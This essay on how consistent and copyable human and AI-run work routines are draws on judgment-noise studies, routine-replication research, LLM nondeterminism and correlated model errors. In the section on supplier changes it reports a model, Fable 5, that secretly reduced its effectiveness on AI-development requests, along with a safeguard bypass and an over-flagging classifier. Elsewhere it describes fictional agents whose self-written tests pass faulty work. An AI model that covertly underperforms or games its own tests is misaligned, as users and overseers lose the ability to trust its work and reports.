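Written rules reduced this variation. Congress created a commission to write mandatory sentencing guidelines, which set a fairly narrow range of sentences for each combination of crime and criminal record. The expected difference in sentence length between judges fell from 17% in 1986 and 1987 to 11% between 1988 and 1993. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The legal scholar Crystal Yang later studied the sentences of nearly 400,000 defendants and found that the extra prison time from being assigned a harsh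 judge had doubled. So a company can make its employees' decisions somewhat more consistent by giving them tighter rules, and doesn't necessarily need AI. The employees may dislike those rules, as three-quarters of federal judges preferred the advisory system.

The results are hard to reconcile with Hannan and Freeman's argument that selection favors reliable organizations, since a large insurer's quotes differed by half depending on which employee prepared them. This variation probably persists partly because most clients see only one quote. Clients who do notice it can leave. Kahneman and colleagues describe a financial firm whose longtime customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

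The human benchmark is also much harder to beat in some jobs than in others. Kahneman and colleagues describe bank and post office clerks as practically free of noise, because strict rules leave them so little to decide. Most requests at the refund desk are similar, since the clerk only has to check whether the goods have been opened and whether the 30 days have passed. An AI agent that gets one in 50 of these requests wrong may well be less reliable than a clerk. An agent has more room to improve on clerks in exceptional cases, such as a regular customer who is two days late, where clerks probably disagree most.

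### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it, but any sensible person would drop the prediction.

A "broken leg" is a fact that is easy to verify and almost settles the question. A loan officer has found one if she learns that an applicant's employer closed yesterday. Her impression that the applicant was evasive probably doesn't qualify, though she may find it just as convincing.

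Formulas also go wrong when conditions change. A bank's formula fitted to loans from good years will underestimate defaults in a recession, and it will do so for every applicant until someone corrects it. Kahneman and colleagues therefore want managers to monitor algorithms and keep the authority to overrule them in clear-cut cases.

The evidence on whether it helps to let people override a rule is mixed. In "Discretion in Hiring" (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had started testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire an applicant over someone with a higher score. Those who did this more often ended up with employees who quit or lost their jobs sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on relevant facts that the test missed, the people they made exceptions for should have stayed longer.

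In "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. They report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so judges can improve on the algorithm, though apparently few do.

People do better when they know something specific that the formula lacks. In "Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments" (2009), Robert Fildes and his co-authors examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, where staff had often adjusted the computer's forecasts by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Planners usually have a reason for a large adjustment, such as a coming promotion, but may make small ones without any particular reason.

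People can also catch a broken formula. In "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one.

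This matters for the middle levels of autonomy, such as a shop that employs a clerk to approve or override the agent's large refunds. She makes refunds more reliable if she stops the agent only when an order has plainly been mixed up. But if she also changes decisions that merely feel too generous, she puts back some of the noise that the shop was trying to remove.

### Language models are not fixed formulas

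Much of the case for replacing human judgment with software assumes that software is consistent. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony said that an algorithm will keep producing the same judgments as long as it doesn't change. This is true of a formula that adds five test scores, but a language model normally generates each word partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, a model running on a company's servers can give different answers to the same question.

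In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often models change their answers when asked the same hard legal question repeatedly. They took 500 US appeals that judges had decided two to one, summarized the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked three models from 2024 which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

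These figures are less alarming than they look. The experiment counted a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, so a model with a 5% chance of departing from its usual answer would be counted as unstable on about 64% of questions. The experiment also used only cases on which human judges had disagreed. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments, which is also how judges come to disagree.

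Making the models more consistent would not have made them much more accurate here, because they agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, which is about the rate expected from chance. In Goldberg's argument, removing noise from judgments improves accuracy only if the underlying policy is good.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. They put each question to 26 models, 20 times per model. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered these questions while the rest gave ideal amounts instead. The spread of answers differed clearly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers usually varied less. On the landlord question, most models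 gave 24 hours almost every time.

But the models' answers were also skewed relative to people's. Their median answer allowed the government to detain an immigrant for 90 days before deportation, compared with 10 days for the human participants. Their answers also let an employer keep a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with six months for the participants. On a few questions, including the one on detention, the models' answers also varied more than people's did.

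These leanings matter because the average squared error of a set of estimates is the square of their average error plus their variance. If a team of adjusters estimates claims $3,000 too low on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, its typical error is $5,000 (the square root of 3,000² + 4,000²). A model that is always $3,000 too low would be more accurate than the adjusters, but one that is always $6,000 too low would be less accurate. The second model would still do very well in a noise audit, because its error never varies.

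A further difficulty with Patel and colleagues' comparison is that each person answered once, while the models' answers vary both between repeated attempts by the same model and between different models. A company that uses a single model cares mostly about the variation between repeated attempts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the two separately for models that evaluate other models' answers. It found that the same model repeated its verdict 86% of the time, but different models agreed only 76% of the time. Two earlier studies had found that people agreed with one another on 81% and 66% of such comparisons. So switching models, or hiring a different person, would change more verdicts than running the same model again.

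Agreement among models is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did, but the pattern they shared did not match the human scores.

A formula is also more consistent than a language model because it uses only the inputs on its list. A refund formula gives a polite letter and a misspelled one the same result if the dates and goods are the same. A language model takes the whole letter as input, so it might pick up a relevant fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, but irrelevant wording can also affect its decision.

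*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested this by adding social-media fillers and other surface changes to texts that models used to choose between options. The changes altered about 12% of Llama's decisions in some conditions, even with its randomness turned off. Each single type of change altered about 2% of decisions by the most robust model, a version of GPT. Newer and larger models tended to be more robust. Even at 2%, about four of the refund desk's 200 daily requests would get a different result if the customers wrote more casually.

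Models can also be too rigid. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. Whether this counts for or against the model depends on whether a judge ought to consider the defendant's story.

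There is less evidence from medicine. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models with human experts who assess disability. Both groups rated how well a person functioned and decided whether to grant a benefit. Neither group's ratings were significantly related to its decisions. Asking a model the same question twice would not reveal this problem, because it could give the same answer both times and that answer could still not fit its own assessment.

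Companies can reduce the random part of a model's noise by asking it the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. Averaging 29 psychologists improved accuracy more than imitating one of them did, but few clinics can pay 29 people to read every file. Asking a model five times costs very little. If it gives its usual verdict in 86% of independent attempts, the majority of five will match that verdict about 98% of the time. On a close case, where the usual verdict comes up only 55% of the time, the majority will match it 59% of the time. Voting also does not correct a bias that all five attempts share.

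### From single judgments to a working operation

Nearly all these experiments score one judgment at a time, on a case already written up. Real operations have to collect the facts first, and they often get a chance to correct a judgment afterward. The insurance company's adjusters, for example, go on to negotiate with the claimant's lawyer. Two adjusters whose first estimates differ by 43% might settle for nearly the same amount, so the final payments might vary less than the estimates in the audit. An operation can also be less reliable than its individual judgments, as when an agent judges every refund correctly but sends the money to the wrong account, or makes a small mistake early in a long task that spoils everything after it.

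*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that came closer to testing a whole operation. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most low-risk images then went to one radiologist instead of two.

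Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the reading work by 44%. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, including those that the program had missed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is stronger evidence than a test on stored images because it followed what happened to the women afterward. But no group in the trial was screened by AI alone. The AI could determine how many radiologists looked at an image, and a radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

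## Field studies of copying routines between human workplaces

Other hospitals that want to match the results of the Swedish screening trial will have to reproduce its way of working with their own radiologists and machines. Companies often attempt such copying, and it often goes badly even when the original is in the next building. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that otherwise comparable units of one company frequently differed in performance by a factor of two, and sometimes ten. If AI-run operations have an advantage because software is easy to copy, the size of that advantage depends on how much trouble people have copying routines.

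### Why a manual is not enough

The classic explanation of why routines are hard to copy is in Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They retell a story from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had watched a factory in Hungary install an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. The machine ran for a whole year without making a single flawless bulb, while an identical one worked well in Germany, presumably because the Germans knew something about running it that the Hungarians didn't.

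Polanyi calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, but most don't know they do this, so they can't teach it. Nelson and Winter think words convey algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. People can also explain more than usual when they have to. In a few emergencies, someone on the radio has talked a passenger through landing a small plane.

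Much of what an employee knows is which action to take in response to which signal. A crane operator learns what a colleague's hand signal means, and a clerk learns how panicked a manager sounds when a job really is urgent. A signal is useless unless both people have learned it, so an organization's knowledge is more than a collection of individual skills.

Nelson and Winter conclude that organizations remember mainly by doing. Companies keep files and manuals, but a complete written account would cost too much and would still omit tacit knowledge. Nobody needs such an account as long as everyone does the job every day. This kind of memory fades with disuse, however, and one person's lapse puts colleagues in situations they haven't practiced either. Drills help, but they cost money and never quite match real conditions. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, likewise note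 that organizations have difficulty retrieving old, unused skills, although routines in regular use can survive a lot of staff turnover.

A routine is also a truce between supervisors and staff, who have settled, usually without saying so, how much work is normal and which rules people may bend. A manual may list the start of the day as 9:00 when everyone knows that little happens before 9:30. Some employees won't help copy a routine because they would have to reveal how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take.

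These problems affect a single workplace too. Winter (1995), in *Four Rs of Profitability*, treats staying in business as a kind of copying, since a firm has to replace its machines and employees while keeping its routine. When the only person who understands a job leaves, the successor has to work much of it out again and usually does it somewhat differently. Maintaining Hannan and Freeman's reproducible structure therefore takes continual effort, though Nelson and Winter think it is easier to keep a routine going than to copy it closely elsewhere.

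### What obstructs copying inside a company

Szulanski wanted to know why good practices don't spread within a firm, where secrecy and patents are less of an obstacle. He surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, on 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices, such as procedures for developing software. Each practice required many people to coordinate their work. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it, and a third party, and he got back 271 of them.

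Respondents reported how much trouble each transfer had caused and to what extent each of nine possible barriers had been present. Szulanski used canonical correlation, a method that weights the barriers and the measures of trouble so that the two weighted totals correlate as closely as possible.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background to absorb the practice | .53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | .34 |
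| Distant or difficult relationship between the units | .33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | .18 |
| Company setting discourages transfers | .10 |
| Practice is unproven | .09 |
| Recipient doubts the source's reliability | .09 |
| Source lacks motivation | .05 |
| Recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −.25 |

The three largest weights belong to barriers of knowledge and communication, although managers usually blame motivation, especially the "not invented here" attitude. A bonus for cooperating would do little to help a unit that cannot understand the routine it is trying to adopt.

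The negative weight at the bottom looks odd, since it means that units with a poor ability to retain practices had *less* trouble. Szulanski tentatively suggests that this is because he measured the transfers only four to eight months after the recipients began using the new practice, when units that were good at retaining practices were still holding on to the old one. If he is right, the ability that makes a unit's work reproducible also makes it resist change, which is Hannan and Freeman's third assumption on a small scale.

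The study's main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, because many respondents had skipped questions about the outcome. A second analysis with 142 gave the same top three barriers, but the smaller weights changed. Szulanski also chose companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to. If motivation was high in all of them, as it may have been, the study would understate how much a lack of motivation matters elsewhere. The companies were also asked to favor transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, while abandoned transfers mostly went unnoticed, so the results can't be used to estimate how often copying fails.

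### Copy first, adapt later

If nobody knows exactly why a routine works, one sensible approach is to copy all of it. Winter and Szulanski developed this idea in "Replication as Strategy" (2001), about companies such as McDonald's that grow by opening many similar outlets. In their account, a company first experiments until it has a working outlet and some idea of which features are worth reproducing. (They call an ideal understanding of those features the "Arrow core," after the economist Kenneth Arrow.) The company then freezes the design and copies it exactly, using a working outlet as the template.

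A template, meaning the working site being copied, shows details that the author of a manual never thought to include. When a new outlet's bread comes out dry, its manager can watch the bakers at the old one. Szulanski and Winter (2002), in *Getting It Right the Second Time*, therefore advise companies to make changes only after the copy is running. An owner who changes ten things before opening and then loses money won't know whether the cause was the changes or a mistake in copying the rest.

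If each new site instead works out its own methods, Winter argues, the firm has to relearn what it already knows, and the old site's profits are a poor guide to the new one's. But copying people's work reduces output at the old site, because experienced staff have to train the newcomers or move to the new site. This limits how fast a firm can grow, whereas copying an AI agent's files does not take the original away from its work. Nelson and Winter suggest that the lost output is often tolerable, because a few veterans may be enough to get a new plant going and the old plant can usually spare them.

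Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy is the most famous example. Chip plants used to lose output when a process moved from the plant that developed it to the plants that would use it for mass production, partly because engineers at each new plant made what they thought were improvements. Under the policy, which Chris McDonald of Intel described in a 1998 article, engineers copy everything that might affect the process unless this is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive advantage. They then compare the two plants in stages, from inputs such as gas flows to the finished chips. Intel even uses the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*.

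A chip plant has so many details that buying the same paint is cheaper than finding out whether paint matters. Suppose a new plant differs from the original in 500 small ways, and each difference has a 1% chance of spoiling the chips. The chance that none of them does is below 1%. On average, five would do harm, and the engineers would have to find those five among the 500.

Exact copying also reproduces mistakes. If the original plant has a fault that appears only after two years, every copy will have it. Not all successful chains freeze their design. Jonsson and Foss, in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), argue that the furniture retailer IKEA has not followed the rigid two-phase strategy. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott, in *Redesigning routines for replication*, consider settings so new that exact copying is not entirely appropriate and a firm has to redesign its routine before copying it.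 The redesign they studied failed.

### Franchise outlets that left the template

*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) is the most direct study of exact copying. It tests whether franchise outlets that depart from the template are more likely to close. A 2007 version, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, covered nearly 2,500 outlets of an American chain that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. All had opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period, after an average of 3.4 years.

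The chain recommended 12 products and specified how much each should contribute to sales, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales differed from this mix. They adjusted for the outlet's size, its past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors. An outlet one standard deviation away from the recommended mix was twice as likely to fail. The risk also doubled for outlets whose share of sales from unlisted products was one standard deviation higher.

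Failure was rare, so a doubled risk was still small. If an ordinary outlet had a 4% chance of closing, one that strayed this far would have had about an 8% chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain. An owner whose photocopying business is collapsing may start selling greeting cards, which then look like the reason for the failure. The adjustment for past growth reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not say which outlets made the most profit.

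The chain studied had also already succeeded. A company with a bad template rarely gets to 2,500 outlets, and outlets that ignored a bad template may well have stayed open longer than those that followed it. A study of a successful chain can therefore show that departures from a proven design tend to go with failure, but not that exact copying is wise for a firm that doesn't yet know whether its design is any good. The argument for Hannan and Freeman's first theorem has the same gap.

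The benefit of faithful copying may also wear off. Metcalf's *When innovation hurts* describes research on franchises that expand overseas by Robert Jensen, who co-wrote the franchise study. Networks that adapted to local markets early grew less, but after eight years this effect had faded and local adaptation became more important.

### Routines that change as people perform them

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland doubt that anyone can copy a routine exactly. In a 2003 article, "Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change," they distinguish the general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from what particular people do on a particular day (its performative aspect). A university department's general idea of hiring a professor may be to advertise, read applications, interview and vote. But each search runs differently, because one candidate has a competing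 offer and another can't travel in March.

On their account, these variations help keep the routine working. People improvise in a new situation, and if that succeeds they may do it again, until it becomes part of how everyone thinks the job is done. A written procedure is separate from both the idea of the routine and its performance, so someone who copies only the procedure gets a document without the habit of adjusting it. Levitt and March raised a similar worry about computers in 1988. They argued that automation makes an organization apply its stored routines more reliably but removes the accidental experiments that happen when people half-remember them.

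This contradicts the franchise study less than it seems to, because the researchers measured what the outlets sold and had no record of how staff served each customer. An outlet could keep photocopying at 36% of its sales while its staff handled every difficult order in their own way. The disagreement matters in practice when a company has to decide which variations to permit. D'Adderio (2014), in *The replication dilemma unravelled*, describes the tension between preserving what made the original valuable and responding to opportunities and threats at the new site.

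### When rivals can copy too

A routine that is easy for its owner to copy may be just as easy for a competitor to copy. *Replication Without Imitation at Moderate Complexity*, a 2001 paper by Jan Rivkin, uses a computer simulation in which a firm tries to reproduce its own successful strategy while rivals try to imitate it. The firm makes few errors because it can consult the original, while its rivals have to guess more of the details.

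A simple calculation, separate from Rivkin's model, shows why complexity matters. Suppose a strategy works only if every detail is right, and its owner gets each detail right 99% of the time while a rival does so 90% of the time.

| Number of details | Owner's chance of success | Rival's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 500 | below 1% | practically none |

According to Bengtsson and Lindkvist's summary, the simulation gave the same pattern. The owner of a simple strategy soon loses its advantage, the owner and its imitators both fail to copy a very complex strategy, and the owner benefits most when the strategy is moderately complex.

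Being easy to copy can therefore help a routine spread through a population of firms without helping the firm that invented it. If a refund desk consists of a rented AI model and two pages of instructions, any competitor who obtains the pages can set up the same desk. The inventor's customers then have no particular reason to stay, even if the desk is very reliable.

### What has to be copied

Winter thought the list of things a routine depends on could go on more or less indefinitely, but most of them fall under five headings. If the online shop wanted a second refund desk in another country to work as well as the first, it would need to reproduce:

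- the instructions, including exceptions that the clerks make but never wrote down;
- the skill to apply them, such as telling from a blurry photo whether a customer has used a coat;
- the equipment, including the order database and the payment system;
- the relationships, so that the warehouse answers when a clerk calls about a missing parcel;
- the local conditions, such as consumer law, postal delays and what customers expect of a shop.

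Copying an AI agent's model and instruction file could supply the first item and much of the second. The shop would still have to build or find the other three.

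## Technical tests of whether an AI routine can be copied exactly

Intel's engineers had to compare chip plants in stages because no one could be sure which of a plant's details mattered. Checking a copied file is much easier, since a computer can confirm in seconds that every bit matches. A company can therefore be certain that it has copied the written parts of an AI routine exactly, but not equally certain that the copy will behave like the original, or that either will behave the same way next year.

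### What an AI routine consists of

An agent's behavior depends on more than its model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues for comparing the complete configuration, including the model, instructions, memory, tools, harness logic and interaction history. A harness is the ordinary program that sends the model requests and carries out the actions it chooses. If the online shop opened a second refund desk, the parts would copy as follows.

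| Part | At the refund desk | What the second desk gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The billions of numbers that the model learned in training | An exact copy if the shop has the file, and otherwise access to whatever the supplier is running |
| Instructions | The refund policy and two pages of guidance | An exact copy |
| Harness | The program that passes letters to the model and pays the refunds | An exact copy |
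| Memory | The agent's notes on earlier cases | An exact copy, though notes about the first shop's customers may mislead it |
| Tools | Connections to the order database and payment system | The connecting code, but not the systems at the other end |
| Surrounding data | Orders, prices and customers' letters | Very little, since the second shop has its own |

Even if the other rows are copied exactly, small differences in the last two can make the routine fail. An agent that reads 03/04 as March 4 will misapply the 30-day limit at a shop whose database uses 03/04 for April 3. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability to cope with such changes and its consistency under identical conditions as separate parts of reliability.

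### Duplicating the best workers

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. A firm of people has to find and train each good engineer, but an AI firm could copy its best one a million times, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." It could spread the cost of training over all the copies and so afford to give them much deeper expertise than any employee has. It could also copy a whole team whose skills fit together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

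Patel connects this to selection by citing the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people and so cannot replicate themselves, perhaps not even from one year to the next. Hannan and Freeman's reproducible structure partly solves this problem. Patel thinks AI firms would solve it completely, which would let a successful firm serve as the template for its descendants and make selection work much faster.

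Copying a model's weights avoids the problem that stopped the Hungarian light bulb machine, because nobody has to put the tacit knowledge into words. But Patel is describing future systems, and he gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. He also expects that once labor is easy to copy, a firm's advantage will come from data and intellectual property that its rivals can't get.

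His argument also requires the firm to control the model, and a firm that rents a model does not control it. It further requires a thousand copies to be worth about as much as a thousand good employees, which is doubtful wherever employees are useful because they make different mistakes.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the setting that turns off random choice, it always takes the most probable one. Its answers can still vary because of rounding in the calculations.

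The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

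Repeating the same calculation on the same chip 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware for results that varied between runs. The chips that run AI models contain many processors working at once, and if the software added each result as it arrived, the order of addition would change from run to run, which could change the total. Software for running language models rarely adds numbers this way.

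The main cause is batch size. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. A large batch gives every processor enough work that each can complete whole sums by itself, but a small one would leave some idle, so the software splits a sum among several processors and combines the subtotals. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the server is. A different order changes the last digits of some probabilities, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one the model picks. Every later token then builds on that choice, so the wording of a shop's reply to a customer can depend on how many other people are using the supplier's servers at that moment.

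Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City."

The researchers then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second team built the method into SGLang, a program for running models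 on servers.

The differences among the 80 texts are less worrying than they sound, since Queens is in New York City and a biography can be worded in many ways. But on a close question, a rounding difference could change the conclusion, which may partly explain why the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested on split court decisions sometimes switched sides at temperature zero.

The fix also does not guarantee that a copy on other machines will match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can change a model's answers. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially sensitive because a small difference near the start can change the rest of the working. Two shops with identical files may therefore need matching hardware to get identical answers.

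The fix ensures that the same letter always gets the same answer, but that would help a refund desk less than it seems, because the desk almost never receives the same letter twice. The model is still just as sensitive to how customers word their letters.

### What the supplier can change

A company that downloads a model's weights can keep them for as long as it likes. If it rents the model instead, the supplier can change or withdraw it. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, was both changed and withdrawn within a month.

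From the start, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, the model would detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. This change was the hardest for customers to see. Willison (2026), a blog post of June 11, reports that Anthropic apologized after a public outcry and agreed to make these limits visible. Until then, a customer who got poor results on such work could not easily have known whether the cause was its own instructions or the supplier.

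The withdrawal came the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

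According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. A shop that had built its refund desk on Fable 5 could not have run the desk during the 19 days the model was unavailable, even with exact copies of its instructions, harness and memory.

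The model behaved slightly differently after it returned because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The system notified users of each block and sent the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A software company that used the same instructions on June 11 and July 2 could therefore have had some of its work done by a different model.

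The practical damage was probably small. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the business research firm Forrester, notes that most companies had not yet built the new model into their products. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be much more serious. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the government's approach as a de facto licensing system and notes that officials had not published the framework behind it. In October, companies still could not look up which models it covered.

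Forrester recommends having substitute models and testing them before they are needed, but warns that switching takes redesign because models behave differently. For example, a shop might instruct its agent to be generous to regular customers. One model might treat anyone with five orders as a regular, and its replacement anyone with two, so the shop's routine would change even though its instructions had not.

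Suppliers also routinely retire old models, which forces every customer still using them to switch. A human refund desk usually loses one clerk at a time, and the remaining clerks can show the new one how they treat regular customers. Changing the model is like replacing all the clerks at once, with none left to train the new ones.

### When copies make the same mistake

Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks in different branches. Each handles one request a day and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the company makes 10 errors a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the company replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of an agent that also errs 1% of the time, but the copies all err on the same days, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation rises to about 99. On average, the copies make no errors on 99 days out of 100 and get all 1,000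 requests wrong on the remaining day.

Errors that only partly coincide can still have a large effect. If r is the correlation between any two workers' errors, the variance of the daily total is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999r).

| Correlation between errors | Average errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

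Copies that always err together look ideal on Hannan and Freeman's cross-sectional measure, because every branch performs exactly alike on any given day. A customer who uses only one branch can't tell the copies from the independent clerks, since both make an error in about one of 100 visits. The extra variance affects whoever is responsible for the total number of errors. If the company can correct up to 50 errors a day, the clerks will practically never exceed that limit, while the copies will exceed it about three or four times a year.

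Copies make the same mistakes mainly when they face the same kind of case, such as a new receipt format that all of them misread. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. When one model answered the same question twice, the two errors had a correlation of about 0.91. Averaging cancels the random differences between answers but not the error they share, so at that correlation, averaging 30 answers removes about as much error as averaging 1.1 independent ones (30 / [1 + 29 × 0.91]).

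Tests can also contain the same error as the routine they check. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) describes a fictional company whose agents connect online stores to accounting software. The agents copy a faulty published example that records sales tax as revenue, then write their tests from the same example, so the tests pass. Once an accountant notices, the agents can reverse every wrong entry overnight, which would be hard for 40 separate bookkeepers. But any tax return that an accountant has already prepared from those books still needs revising.

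The calculation also idealizes the clerks somewhat by treating their errors as independent. Real clerks learn from the same manual and get the same wrong price list. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If clerks' errors were that correlated, the standard deviation would be between 32 and 55 instead of 3. Errors in simple clerical work are probably less correlated than that, but the gap between the clerks and the copies is still likely to be smaller than the two extremes suggest.

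### Whether different models make different mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use several models from different suppliers. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured in several ways since 2025.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one dataset of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, which makes it harder for a firm to get both quality and variety.

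They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so not all of the difference is error, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on a better ranking from another.

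Newer models still share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. A few of the hardest questions were faulty or referred to documents that the models didn't have, which explains some of the shared errors.

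Using a second top supplier may add little variety in errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. Yet the most varied groups did not always give the most accurate majority votes, since a weaker model also adds its own mistakes.

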